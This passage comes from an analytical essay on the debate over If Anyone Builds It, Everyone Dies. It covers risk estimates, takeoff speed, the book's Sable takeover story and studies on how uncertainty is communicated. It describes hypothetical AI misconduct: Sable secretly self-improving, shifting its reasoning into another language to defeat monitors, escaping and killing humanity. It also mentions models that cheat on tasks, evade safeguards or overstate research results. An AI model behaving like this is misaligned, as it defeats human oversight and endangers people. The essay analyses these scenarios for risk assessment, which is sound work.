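| Anonymous alignment researcher | 25% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
| Same researcher | 85% | Permanent human disempowerment by 2100 |
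| AI researchers, 2023 | Mean about 14%, median 5–10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |

AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* describes the anonymous researcher as a professor on the alignment team of a major AI lab. He seems moderate about the risk of extinction but extremely pessimistic about disempowerment, so ranking him against Arnold or MacAskill would be meaningless without saying which outcome the ranking covers.

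Averaging experts' probabilities can also mislead. In *Experts are highly concerned*, Hinton puts the risk above 50 percent on his own judgement and lowers it to between 10 and 20 percent because other people disagree. Both answers are honest, but averaging the lower one with other experts' figures counts those experts' views twice.

Few of these numbers are conditional on someone building superintelligence, as the book's thesis is. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent includes the chance that nobody ever builds it, but removing that stage raises the figure only to 2.9 percent. Most of Bentham's Bulldog's disagreement with the book is therefore about what would happen after superintelligence was built.

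Currier (2025) quotes a book review that uses survey answers as some support for Yudkowsky. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about it, and Yudkowsky has thought about it for most of his life. This is weak support, because 9 percent is still very far from 99 and people who are already worried have more reason to keep thinking about the subject.

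### Harms's distinction

Bentham's Bulldog repeatedly criticised the book for not showing that extreme pessimism is warranted. Harms replied that this misunderstands the book's purpose. It defends a claim about the world, that if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, everyone will die, but not the further claim that readers should believe this with more than 90 percent probability. Similarly, a historian can make a good case that a famous letter is a forgery without telling readers how confident they ought to be.

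Harms, a researcher at MIRI, the organization behind the book, shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism but says it comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none, which a short introductory book can't convey. He thinks non-experts who end up about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading it are making a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a wild and controversial subject after one book.

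The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fit the book perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares do tell readers how confident to be, though not as a percentage. They say that they aren't exaggerating, and they count extinction as an easy call, like predicting that ice will melt. A reader who believes them will end up with the confidence that Harms says readers shouldn't have. The Argument's reviewer, who agrees with about half of what they say, found it maddening that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states".

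A commenter on Harms's essay thought that Bentham's Bulldog's criticism was valid and that Harms had missed something. The commenter had already published a review complaining that the book never really argues for its title, but agreed with Harms that a short, accessible book couldn't justify near-certainty and shouldn't try to. The commenter thought the introduction should have said so, and drafted a disclaimer for it in the authors' voice. In the draft, the authors admit that they can't fully explain why they are almost certain, because they have spent decades on the question and there are too many considerations. They promise only the basic arguments. If readers finish the book understanding why superintelligence might kill everyone, but not why the authors think it inevitable, "then we have accomplished what we set out to do". The draft refers anyone who wants the rest to the online resources.

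The commenter also wanted a summary of where the confidence came from, even one too short to persuade anybody. Years earlier, the commenter had asked Yudkowsky at a conference why his estimate was so high. His answer was about rockets and didn't seem like an explanation.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky, saying that other researchers put too much hope in "unknown unknowns" and that he doesn't. The participant thought no short summary could satisfy everybody, since each reader gets stuck on a different step, and said that 99 percent isn't very high in log-odds. They were more than 99 percent sure of many things, but couldn't think of one that several people like Paul Christiano considered more likely false than true. They said Christiano puts the chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI at about 20 percent.

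The proposed disclaimer is good. It would have taken about half a page, and the authors wouldn't have had to sound less sure than they are. It would also have spared them the complaint that they promise a proof but give only a warning, though the worry that their overconfidence damages other people's credibility might have remained. Its one flaw is the word "inevitable", which is stronger than what the authors claim.

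### How far one book should move a reader

Bayes' rule, which also governs how much an AI's friendly talk should reassure anyone, can test Harms's advice to readers. A reader who starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. At 95 percent, the odds are 19 to 1. To get from one to the other, she needs evidence that is

19 ÷ (1/9) = 171

times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 50 percent, she needs evidence only 19 times likelier. Bentham's Bulldog, starting from 2.6 percent, would need a factor of about 710.

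A factor of 171 is hard to reach but not absurd. Five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would give a factor of 243. But the book's chapters aren't independent evidence, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about how training shapes an AI's goals, several of their other arguments become weaker too.

A work of advocacy can also justify only limited confidence in a reader who can't check its arguments. If talented people arguing for a false claim could write a book this convincing one time in ten, reading it should multiply her odds that the claim is true by ten at most. That would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 53 percent. To get from 10 percent to 95, they would have to succeed no more than one time in 171. A reader who knows the field can do better by testing each argument herself, but the book is written for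 people without that knowledge.

Getting from 10 percent to Nanda's 20 takes a factor of only 2.25. A good book can easily be worth that much.

### Which policies need near-certainty

Nanda's claim that a much lower probability would support many of the same policies is easy to accept for the less demanding ones. Funding alignment research, making companies report dangerous incidents, and enabling governments to halt a training run all make sense at 2.6 percent, and Bentham's Bulldog says as much. He calls even his own estimate of the risk insane, thinks a misaligned superintelligence is more likely to kill you than a car accident, and urges readers to get jobs in alignment.

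A worldwide halt is a harder case, because it might do serious harm. Suppose it would cut the AI risk in half but carries a 5 percent chance of something comparably bad, such as a nuclear war over enforcement or a permanent tyranny. If the AI risk is 95 percent, a halt removes 47.5 points of danger and adds 5. At 20 percent, it removes 10 and adds 5. At 10 percent, it breaks even, and at 2.6 percent, it makes things worse. On these assumptions, a halt is worthwhile if the risk is above 10 percent, which is far from certainty but higher than the most optimistic people worried about AI believe. Scher and colleagues, who argue that 10 percent would justify their treaty, must be assuming that a halt works better or is less dangerous than this.

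The halt also has alternatives. If a big research programme would cut the risk by a quarter without comparable dangers, the halt is the better choice only if the risk is above 20 percent, which is also Nanda's figure. If research would accomplish almost nothing, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the threshold falls back to about 10 percent. So the choice depends at least as much on whether the alternatives work as on the size of the risk. Yudkowsky's dislike of p(doom) looks justified here, because two people who both put the risk at 30 percent could reasonably disagree about the treaty.

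The policies that do seem to need nearly as much confidence as the authors have are the most dangerous and the hardest to undo. One is threatening to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Roose, whose estimate is 5 to 10 percent, rejects air strikes on data centres even if a rogue nation is breaking a treaty. Another is handing all AI development to a single tightly controlled project, the trade-off MacAskill warned of in his comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Abandoning every other kind of safety work would also make sense only if that work were nearly certain to fail.

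Bentham's Bulldog worried that the book leaves people thinking they should try to ban AI and regard everything else as futile. Harms found this strange, since he works on alignment every day at the authors' institute. He sees the disagreement as being over whether the current path of alignment research is enough or the world has to "brake hard" until researchers like him are less confused.

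## Does the argument depend on very fast AI progress?

The speed of takeoff partly determines how long researchers will have to become less confused. In a slow takeoff, developers can study systems that are capable enough to fail in instructive ways but too weak to kill everyone. They can fix the problems they find and test the fixes on the next model. In a fast takeoff, the first really instructive failure might kill everyone.

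How much a slower takeoff reduces the risk depends on how well lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. Suppose the risk of a fatal failure starts at 95 percent, and a round of safety research, from noticing a problem to testing a fix, takes six months. A one-year takeoff then leaves time for two rounds, and a five-year takeoff for ten. If lessons carry over well, each round might remove a quarter of the remaining risk, so two rounds would bring it down to about 53 percent and ten to about 5 percent. If they mostly don't, each round might remove only 2 percent of the remaining risk, leaving about 91 percent after two rounds and 78 percent after ten. At that rate, getting down to 50 percent would take 32 rounds, or sixteen years.

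### Collier's charge

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier accuses the book of relying on a fast takeoff without defending it. She says she is seriously worried about superintelligence herself. In the older version of MIRI's case, which she dates mostly to blog posts from 2005 to 2008, an intelligence explosion produces one AI that can outthink all of humanity, and the process warps whatever values its makers gave it. In that version, the speed of the explosion explains why there would be only one such AI, why nobody could stop it, and why earlier alignment work wouldn't help.

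Collier thinks the book keeps these conclusions but barely mentions their premise, fast takeoff, which gets two sentences in the introduction. The book also says that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test". She thinks that claim makes sense only if today's AI is so different from superintelligence that studying it can't teach us anything. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, she expects developers to get more than one shot. She also points out that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's, and it has spent plenty of time there.

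In the first version of her review, Collier called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". Yudkowsky responded that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. Collier reports his response in the revised version but disagrees. She writes that without some "radical discontinuity", it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

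### Harms's reply

Harms answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but he says one of the most useful things he got from the book was seeing how little its argument depends on one. He checks this by going through another reviewer's summary of the book, which says that superintelligence is possible, that AI minds are alien and opaque, that training won't reliably make them nice, and that almost any AI would want power. None of these claims depends on how quickly AI improves, though Harms grants that a slow takeoff might give people time to learn skills they now lack. He guesses that Collier's real target is the claim that people get only one chance.

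Harms also thinks Collier confuses continuous progress with slow progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, extends existing trends and still ends in an intelligence explosion that kills everyone. Collier had cited it because its AI systems grow dangerous over several years and people have plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replies that nobody expects warning signs to be completely absent. Developers already see a steady trickle of them, he says, and most haven't changed course. The book's argument also doesn't require a single dominant AI. Yudkowsky and Soares write that there might be thousands, all waiting for the right day to act, and they call the question hard in their supplement.

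Harms argues that humanity gets a single chance with superintelligence, as it would with an asteroid noticed too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers' experience of launching spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one shot, however closely the task resembled earlier ones, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible.

Harms then tries to state Collier's view in its strongest form. In a role-playing game, a player fights weak enemies to build skill before the final boss, and developers could similarly practise on weaker AI. Harms thinks there is some truth in this and would like the practice to go on for a long time. But he calls it learning from failures at related and probably easier tasks, not getting a second try at the real one. If a weak AI attempts a takeover and fails, its developers learn something, but they still have no experience with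 an AI that could have succeeded. An AI that can't take over also has little reason to think about doing so, so the first dangerous system might be the first to scheme in earnest. Harms also finds this hard to judge, and says his argument doesn't need it.

Finally, he understands Yudkowsky to think that present research is insufficient, not irrelevant, because alignment is so difficult that even a decade of smooth progress wouldn't solve it.

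### How sure the argument can be without speed

Harms is right about the explosion. In the comments, Collier agreed that she had chosen the most extreme wording and that it wasn't accurate. She still held that the book's argument needs a sharp break of some kind between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods *will* fail, not just that they might. She would have accepted a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone dies. She also said that the book doesn't deal adequately with a strong argument that gradual progress might save us, though she wasn't claiming that it would.

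The claim that present research is insufficient is more reasonable than the claim that it is irrelevant, but it is harder to be certain of. If present research is worth something, more of it should lower the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think it won't lower the risk enough. In his comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of that, given that the work would include help from roughly human-level AI and perhaps extra time gained by keeping such systems under control. Shah, commenting on *The title is reasonable*, said that Collier had made a mistake about the intelligence explosion, but one he could repair immediately. His repaired version was that it isn't clear why the book's arguments should make anyone confident of doom unless takeoff is very fast. He expected the book's defenders to notice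 the mistake and miss the repair.

Harms conceded much of this. He told Collier that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" people will die if they build superintelligence. He added that it would be "dumb" to defend the book by saying that it covers only current alignment techniques, since what matters is whether our future skill will be adequate. It might be easy to predict that a misaligned superintelligence would crush us, but not how advanced alignment science will be when somebody builds one. Another participant thought Yudkowsky and Soares mean that the outcome is obvious unless people learn something surprising, which is less than a proof. That seems a fair reading, but it leaves open how surprising the discovery would have to be.

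### Whether there is a single critical try

Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, went further than Collier in the same comments. He accepts that an intelligence explosion would leave only one chance, but he doesn't expect an explosion. Without one, he doesn't think there will be a decisive AI to align. He compares AI to genetically engineered people. If the technology kept improving, engineered people would eventually surpass everyone else in every respect, but there would be no moment when somebody created "the superhuman", and they would probably gain power through ordinary careers and businesses. He expects AI to take over responsibilities in the same piecemeal way, with developers correcting mistakes as they go, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile to users in 2023.

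One reply defined a critical try as one where people lose control of the world if it fails, whatever they call the system involved. By that definition, Barnett can deny that there will ever be a critical try only if he believes that people can contain every failure, however capable AI becomes. Another commenter thought gradual progress might hide the point of no return. Five years earlier, he said, little of the stock market's value depended on AI, and now people were citing that value as a reason not to ban further development. This is a good reason to worry about a slow takeoff, but it differs from the book's story because people who lose control gradually have many opportunities to stop, even if they don't take them.

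Other reviewers also thought the book assumed a jump in intelligence. The forum question *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes several of them ("FOOM" is an old nickname for the intelligence explosion). MacAskill wrote in his review that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely". He thinks AI could go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, which is fast, but much slower than the "days or seconds" Yudkowsky once considered. He complains that the first part of the book moves straight from current models to strong superintelligence, skipping the period in between, when huge numbers of AI workers could help align the next generation and people would have a better idea of what the first superintelligence would be like.

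MacAskill also borrowed a distinction from Christiano, who agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky often slides between the two claims. Arnold called this a fair complaint about Yudkowsky, although he was defending the book.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who recommended the book to general readers, thought Yudkowsky and Soares do imagine an AI that "goes from zero to scary too fast for anyone to notice". He had argued with them about this before and still didn't understand why they believed it. He could only refer readers to an older essay on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new areas while its alignment doesn't. If someone who has debated Yudkowsky and Soares in person can't explain this part of their view,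 a newcomer is unlikely to find the explanation in the book.

Soares answered this question under *The title is reasonable*. He divides AI development into a period when people can learn from their mistakes and a later one when a mistake is fatal, and he expects them to learn too little in the first to get safely into the second. He said he had tried to explain this in the book, but in less depth than critics might want, because he saw too little hope in their plans to say more to lay readers. He also doubts that people will use the first period well. He recalled that years ago people said nobody would be dumb enough to put a dangerous AI on the internet, yet by 2025 companies were training AI on servers connected to it. This second reason doesn't depend on takeoff speed, because careless developers could also waste the extra rounds of research that slower progress would allow.

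Shlegeris had found earlier arguments with MIRI's defenders frustrating for a related reason. He wanted to discuss what would happen if AI improved gradually, but they kept switching between that question and what they expected to happen. Yudkowsky and Soares can believe both that a fast takeoff is fairly likely and that a slow one would be lethal, but evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

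### The Sable story

The book's longest account of a takeover is the story of Sable, an AI belonging to a fictional company called Galvanic. Galvanic's engineers have discovered a technique, "parallel scaling", that lets a model make much better use of extra computing power. They set Sable to think about hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours overnight. During the night it realises that new skills would help, works out how to change itself through its own training, and forms a plan to escape. Its thoughts also drift into "something of a different language", which defeats the tools meant to monitor them. It escapes and spends the following months preparing its takeover. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Sable eventually kills off humanity with an engineered cancer and that its first targets are AI researchers.

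Harms stresses that Sable controls the planet before it goes through an intelligence explosion or builds the microscopic machines that Collier mocks. According to him, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that the argument doesn't need either. Their caveat is that the plot is one of many ways the future could go, but they say these ways "all lead to the same place" if such a story begins.

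Collier still thinks Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a completely new ability and desire to escape. A commenter replied that the book attributes similar thoughts to earlier models, which weren't clever enough to act on them. He compared Sable's advance to the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, when OpenAI taught its models to use tools, trained them to reason at length before answering, and drew heavily on data from other models. Collier answered that if Sable's abilities are only a stronger form of what earlier models had, it is hard to see why studying those models wouldn't help to contain it. In her view, the book avoids this problem by calling safeguards "shallow" and AI capabilities "deep", and so relies on word choice to decide which prevails.

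Another participant gave her a better answer, which was that monitoring can fail without any leap in intelligence. Suppose an overseer that can't recognise sarcasm reads the thoughts of an earnest model, and the model then learns to be sarcastic. Its words would look much the same, but the overseer would misread them. A small, gradual change could therefore break a safeguard that had worked for years. This supports the authors' worry about old methods failing on new systems, but it doesn't show that developers couldn't notice and fix the problem.

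Arnold thinks the pace of the story is roughly what you'd expect if the graphs of AI progress kept rising as they have been, through better algorithms and more computing. Companies normally test a new technique on a small scale and then multiply the computing by two or more. Greenblatt disagrees. He finds Sable's progress substantially less gradual than in *AI 2027*, which is itself on the fast side of what he expects. Galvanic's engineers are impressed when Sable proves modest theorems, though it can comfortably prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was still unsolved when the book appeared, and he estimates that this proof would cost only about $3 million in computing. He thinks AI that capable should already have transformed the world, but the story barely mentions any such change, and no other company's AI does anything important. He also expects that a company would scale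 up a mediocre version of parallel scaling before it had an excellent one, and would test the result seriously before deploying it.

Arnold replied that smooth trends consist of many small lumps, and that the story has no date, so it might take place ten years from now. He also pointed out that the people in *AI 2027* voluntarily hand over a lot of power because they think they are racing China. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show an AI winning without that help, so their plot needed more steps.

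The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Greenblatt puts the Sable story among the most abrupt 15 percent of the futures he considers possible, and *AI 2027* among the most abrupt 35 percent. The commenter who defended the story against Collier put it at about the 80th percentile of weirdness. Both consider it possible but more sudden than they expect, which makes it a reasonable illustration. Greenblatt says that the simplifications made the story easier to write and that a more gradual version wouldn't necessarily be safe, though he thinks it would be substantially less risky.

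### What the text supports

People in this dispute tend to confuse three claims: that the book's argument requires a fast takeoff, that a fast takeoff only makes the argument stronger, and that the argument requires only a last step that nobody can practice beforehand.

The book's argument doesn't appear to need a fast takeoff. The chapters on what AI systems will want apply at any speed of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment to building a space probe, which engineers may spend ten years testing and still can't repair after launch. The comparison illustrates the claim the book mostly relies on, that nobody can rehearse the last step.

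But a step that can't be rehearsed can still go well. NASA landed Viking 1 on Mars in 1976 at its first attempt, after years of practice on easier problems. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion that everyone *will* die therefore also requires that practice on weaker AI be poor preparation for the real thing. If it is poor enough, as in the example where each round removes 2 percent of the risk, they can give up the fast takeoff and remain very worried. If each round removes a quarter of the risk, nearly all their confidence depends on how much time there is. So a fast takeoff strengthens the argument, but how much depends on how well the lessons from weaker AI carry over. The book defends its premise about those lessons least, and Collier would have had a stronger case if she had aimed at it from the start.

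The book does offer some evidence on this point. By one commenter's count, it gives about ten examples of AI systems getting round safeguards or of supervision failing, and it asks why the next attempt should go better. Collier replied that most such problems had technical fixes or came from companies' incentives, and that they might reflect human laziness more than technical difficulty. Another participant pointed out that companies knew several models were cheating on their tasks but couldn't fix the problem before release. These cases show that developers can be slow to fix a known fault, but not how often a fix that works on one generation of models will fail on a much more capable one.

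*Foom & Doom 1* argues for a sudden takeoff on different grounds. It proposes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and it takes the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. Whoever found this core could build a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI in a world that wasn't ready for it. Lessons from today's language models might then barely apply, though this kind of AI might also fall outside the book's condition about current techniques.

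### AI that does AI research

For systems more like today's, the most likely cause of a fast takeoff is AI taking over the work of AI researchers. MacAskill's best guess is that full automation would compress three to five years of progress at current rates into one year. He puts the chance of a much larger intelligence explosion at 10 to 20 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which he co-wrote, considers a century of technological progress happening in a few years, so his doubts about sudden leaps don't come from expecting slow AI progress.

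Automation could speed up safety research too. If five years of AI progress happen in one year and a round of safety research still takes six months, developers get two rounds. If automation shortens each round to about five weeks, they get ten, the same number as in five years of six-month rounds.

Greenblatt made a calculation like this. He estimated that alignment would need 20 years of work from over 100,000 AI systems, or half a year if they worked at 40 times human speed. He thought it about 65 percent likely that AI would become dangerously more capable before then. But each new generation would also work faster, so he reduced the time needed to about 0.05 years, or 18 days, and put the chance of alignment keeping up at perhaps 80 percent. The calculation assumes that developers have already aligned the first of these systems. Still, it shows that knowing a takeoff's length in months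 is of little use without an estimate of how fast safety work will go.

Research could speed up a great deal without any AI transforming itself overnight. Suppose AI systems choose experiments a quarter as efficiently as the best human experts, and their efficiency doubles every three months. They would match the experts after six months and be four times as efficient as the experts after a year. This would involve no sudden jump, which fits Harms's point that progress can be continuous and still very fast.

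However, an AI could be excellent at choosing which experiment to run next and still be poor at coming up with new ideas. Skill at choosing experiments could shorten takeoff considerably by itself, since human researchers can supply the ideas, as Galvanic's engineers do when they discover parallel scaling. The ability to come up with new ideas would matter more for the kind of intelligence explosion described in Yudkowsky's older writing, where AI improves itself without help.

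An automated researcher might also overstate its results, which would do more harm in safety research than in capabilities research. A developer who tries a training method with overstated results soon discovers that it doesn't work. Nobody can check a method for aligning superintelligence that way without building a superintelligence.

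## How certainty, hedging and alarm affect readers

Much of the dispute over caveats rests on guesses about readers. Nanda worried that the book's confidence would put many people off, while Soares expects people to respond better to a speaker who isn't ashamed of a belief. Nobody appears to have tested either guess on the book, for example by showing the title to one random group of readers and a milder version to another. The closest evidence comes from experiments on sports forecasts, unemployment figures, sea levels and witnesses to a car accident, and from a few studies of messages about AI.

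An author can express doubt in several ways, and readers react to them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares could have given a probability or a range, such as "between 90 and 99 percent". They could have admitted that nobody can know how a superintelligence would behave. Or they could have sounded unsure of themselves by writing "we may be wrong about this, but we're worried".

### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

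Psychologists have long known that people prefer confident advisers. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, asked whether people also prefer advice that expresses no uncertainty. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who heard an adviser's forecast about a sporting event and then made their own. Participants rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between advisers in the other two.

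In research summarized in Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants marked down advisers who said they weren't sure, but not those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose, most picked the adviser whose advice included some uncertainty. People apparently like advisers who are confident in what they know and don't pretend to know exactly what will happen.

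Gaertig and Simmons found one exception. Participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably", the word Mowshowitz would put before "dies". Readers might therefore dislike "everyone probably dies" more than "there is a 95 percent chance that everyone dies", although both express doubt. But with so many comparisons, one odd result could easily be a fluke.

In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people use either the adviser's forecast or their own. In all but one of the studies, people were more inclined to use the adviser's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. Some of these differences were too small to rule out chance, but the results give no sign that a range makes advice less persuasive.

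Sports fans know that games are unpredictable, so an adviser who claims certainty about one may look foolish. But a reader who has just heard of superintelligence doesn't know how much certainty is possible, and may take the book's confident tone as a sign that experts have worked out what will happen.

### Ranges in the news

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, looked at statistics that most readers can't check for themselves. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

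The vague sentence clearly reduced trust in the number, but the effect of the range was small enough to be chance. The researchers then pooled four experiments with 4,249 participants and measured the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the people behind the number fell by only 0.03 with the range and by 0.21 with the vague sentence.

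Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable, and critics who want caveats in the book are hoping for that. An author has more reason to worry about losing readers' trust in himself, but giving a range barely affected that trust. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

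The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article about unemployment saw the rate given as 3.9 percent, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9 percent with a range from 3.7 to 4.1. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they didn't trust it or the statisticians any less.

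The researchers also found that adding "estimated" or "around" to a number didn't make people see it as uncertain, so an author can be satisfied with a caveat that has no effect on readers. The book's softer phrases, "default outcome" and "most direct extrapolation", may have the same weakness. When the researchers doubled the width of a range, people didn't think the number was any more uncertain. People seem to have noticed that there was a range without paying much attention to its size.

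*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from a much larger experiment on COVID-19 statistics. Among 10,519 people, seeing a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

Older research on environmental and health risks gives more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which most people took a range as a sign of government honesty, and a similar one in which opinion was evenly split. In the second study, about a third thought the range made the government seem less competent. A later analysis found that 25 to 49 percent of participants saw ranges as honest and competent, while 8 to 20 percent saw them as the opposite. An average effect near zero can therefore hide a group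 of readers who react badly.

A range can also make a danger seem worse. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* cites earlier findings that people saw more risk when they read a range than a single figure, and that they treated the upper limit as the most reliable number. If readers of a popular book did the same, "somewhere between 20 and 98 percent" would frighten them nearly as much as 98 percent. That should reassure anyone who fears that caveats would weaken the warning, but it would also mean that readers had misunderstood the range.

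### Admitting that nobody can know

A range tells readers how far off an estimate might be, but sometimes a forecaster can't honestly give one. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, compared giving a range with admitting unpredictability. A representative sample of 1,174 Americans read that global warming would raise sea levels by about four feet over the next century. Some also read a worst case, and others read both a worst case of seven feet and a best case of one foot. Half of the participants then read, "Storm surge could make the impacts of sea level rise worse in unpredictable ways."

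Giving both the best and the worst case raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Giving only the worst case didn't help. The statement about storm surge eliminated the gain and left the share with high trust 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* adds that people who read both cases thought rising seas were a more serious problem.

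The gain is better established than the loss. With six versions of the message, each group had only about 200 people, and groups that small can differ by five points by chance. The storm-surge statement also brought up a new danger while admitting ignorance, so another admission of ignorance might not have had the same effect.

Still, the result suggests that readers may react badly if the book dwells on how little we know. Lohn's advice to report ignorance separately from probability is sensible as a way of thinking, but following it in print may have this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares admit ignorance about their "hard calls", such as dates, which doesn't affect their main conclusion. A caveat like "nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave" would be much closer to the climate message, which left the size of the damage open.

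The finding about the best case is more encouraging for critics such as Shlegeris, who complained that the book leaves out the possibility that we will be okay. In Howe's experiment, the message that told people how things might turn out better also gained the most trust.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Most of these experiments end before anyone finds out whether the speaker was right. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) is an exception. In one of its experiments, as described by the British Psychological Society, people compared a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. At first they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

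The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, but people took it as evidence of poor calibration, meaning that the witness's confidence didn't reliably indicate whether he was right, and they trusted the rest of his testimony less. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney had people choose between opposing witnesses in two more experiments, and concluded that listeners rely on confidence when they have no other information, but stop once they can see whether it was justified.

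This supports the worry that a sincere mistake in a title, like the one in Arnold's imagined book about nuclear war, would make readers trust an author less on everything else. A more cautious author who made the same mistake would probably lose less trust. But Tenney and colleagues studied college students judging strangers in an invented case. People who have followed a writer for years may be more or less forgiving.

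Nobody can show that the thesis sentence is wrong before someone builds a superintelligence. Until then, readers can check only Yudkowsky and Soares's other predictions, such as Yudkowsky's old one about the village idiot and Einstein. Their refusal to forecast dates gives them some protection from being caught in an error. But a lay reader who doesn't know their record is like someone who has heard only the first half of the witness experiment, when confidence still makes a witness more believable. If confidence does make the book more persuasive, that is a reason for unease, because these readers lack the evidence that people normally use to correct for confidence.

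### Alarm and the willingness to act

Experiments on fear are relevant to this dispute because "everyone dies" is an extremely frightening message. They don't test caveats directly, because how frightening a message is and how certain it sounds can vary independently.

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) compared 11 ways of motivating people on climate change, using 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was "doom and gloom" material designed to arouse negative emotions. The control group read a literary passage. Participants then reported how strongly they believed in climate change, whether they supported policies to address it, and whether they would share a climate fact on social media. They could also do a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page they finished.

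The gloomy message raised sharing by 12.1 percent, more than any other message, and did so even among people who doubted climate change. But people who read it planted fewer trees. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

Tree planting may have dropped because participants ran out of time or patience. The messages that reduced it were also the ones that took longest to get through. A message that made climate change feel close and personal reduced tree planting too, but a later study, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found that such messages increase people's motivation to make an effort. The result on policy support is harder to explain away. It is also more worrying for the book, because many of its potential readers start out with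 low or moderate belief in the danger. But climate sceptics have often had years to settle into a political position, and few people have been AI sceptics for that long.

Research on health warnings has the same gap between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information and pass it on. Only one measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine than people who saw one without it.

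Theories of fear appeals distinguish threat from efficacy, the sense that one can do something that works. Frightened people who see nothing useful to do may cope by dismissing the message. This idea is plausible but has little direct evidence behind it. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok looked for studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and found only six they could use.

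Readers of the book have something to work for if they think governments might really agree to a halt. Those who think a treaty is hopeless are left with only the threat and may give up, as MacAskill feared. A probability on the cover wouldn't help them much, but hearing about smaller measures that could reduce the risk might.

Sharing also helps this cause more than it would help a tree-planting campaign, because ordinary readers who can't negotiate a treaty can still talk about the danger and tell politicians they care about it. If alarm mainly gets people to pass on the message, that is part of what Yudkowsky and Soares need.

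### Messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest experiments on AI warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three studies in 2024. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risk, the benefits of AI, or immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. A control group read none.

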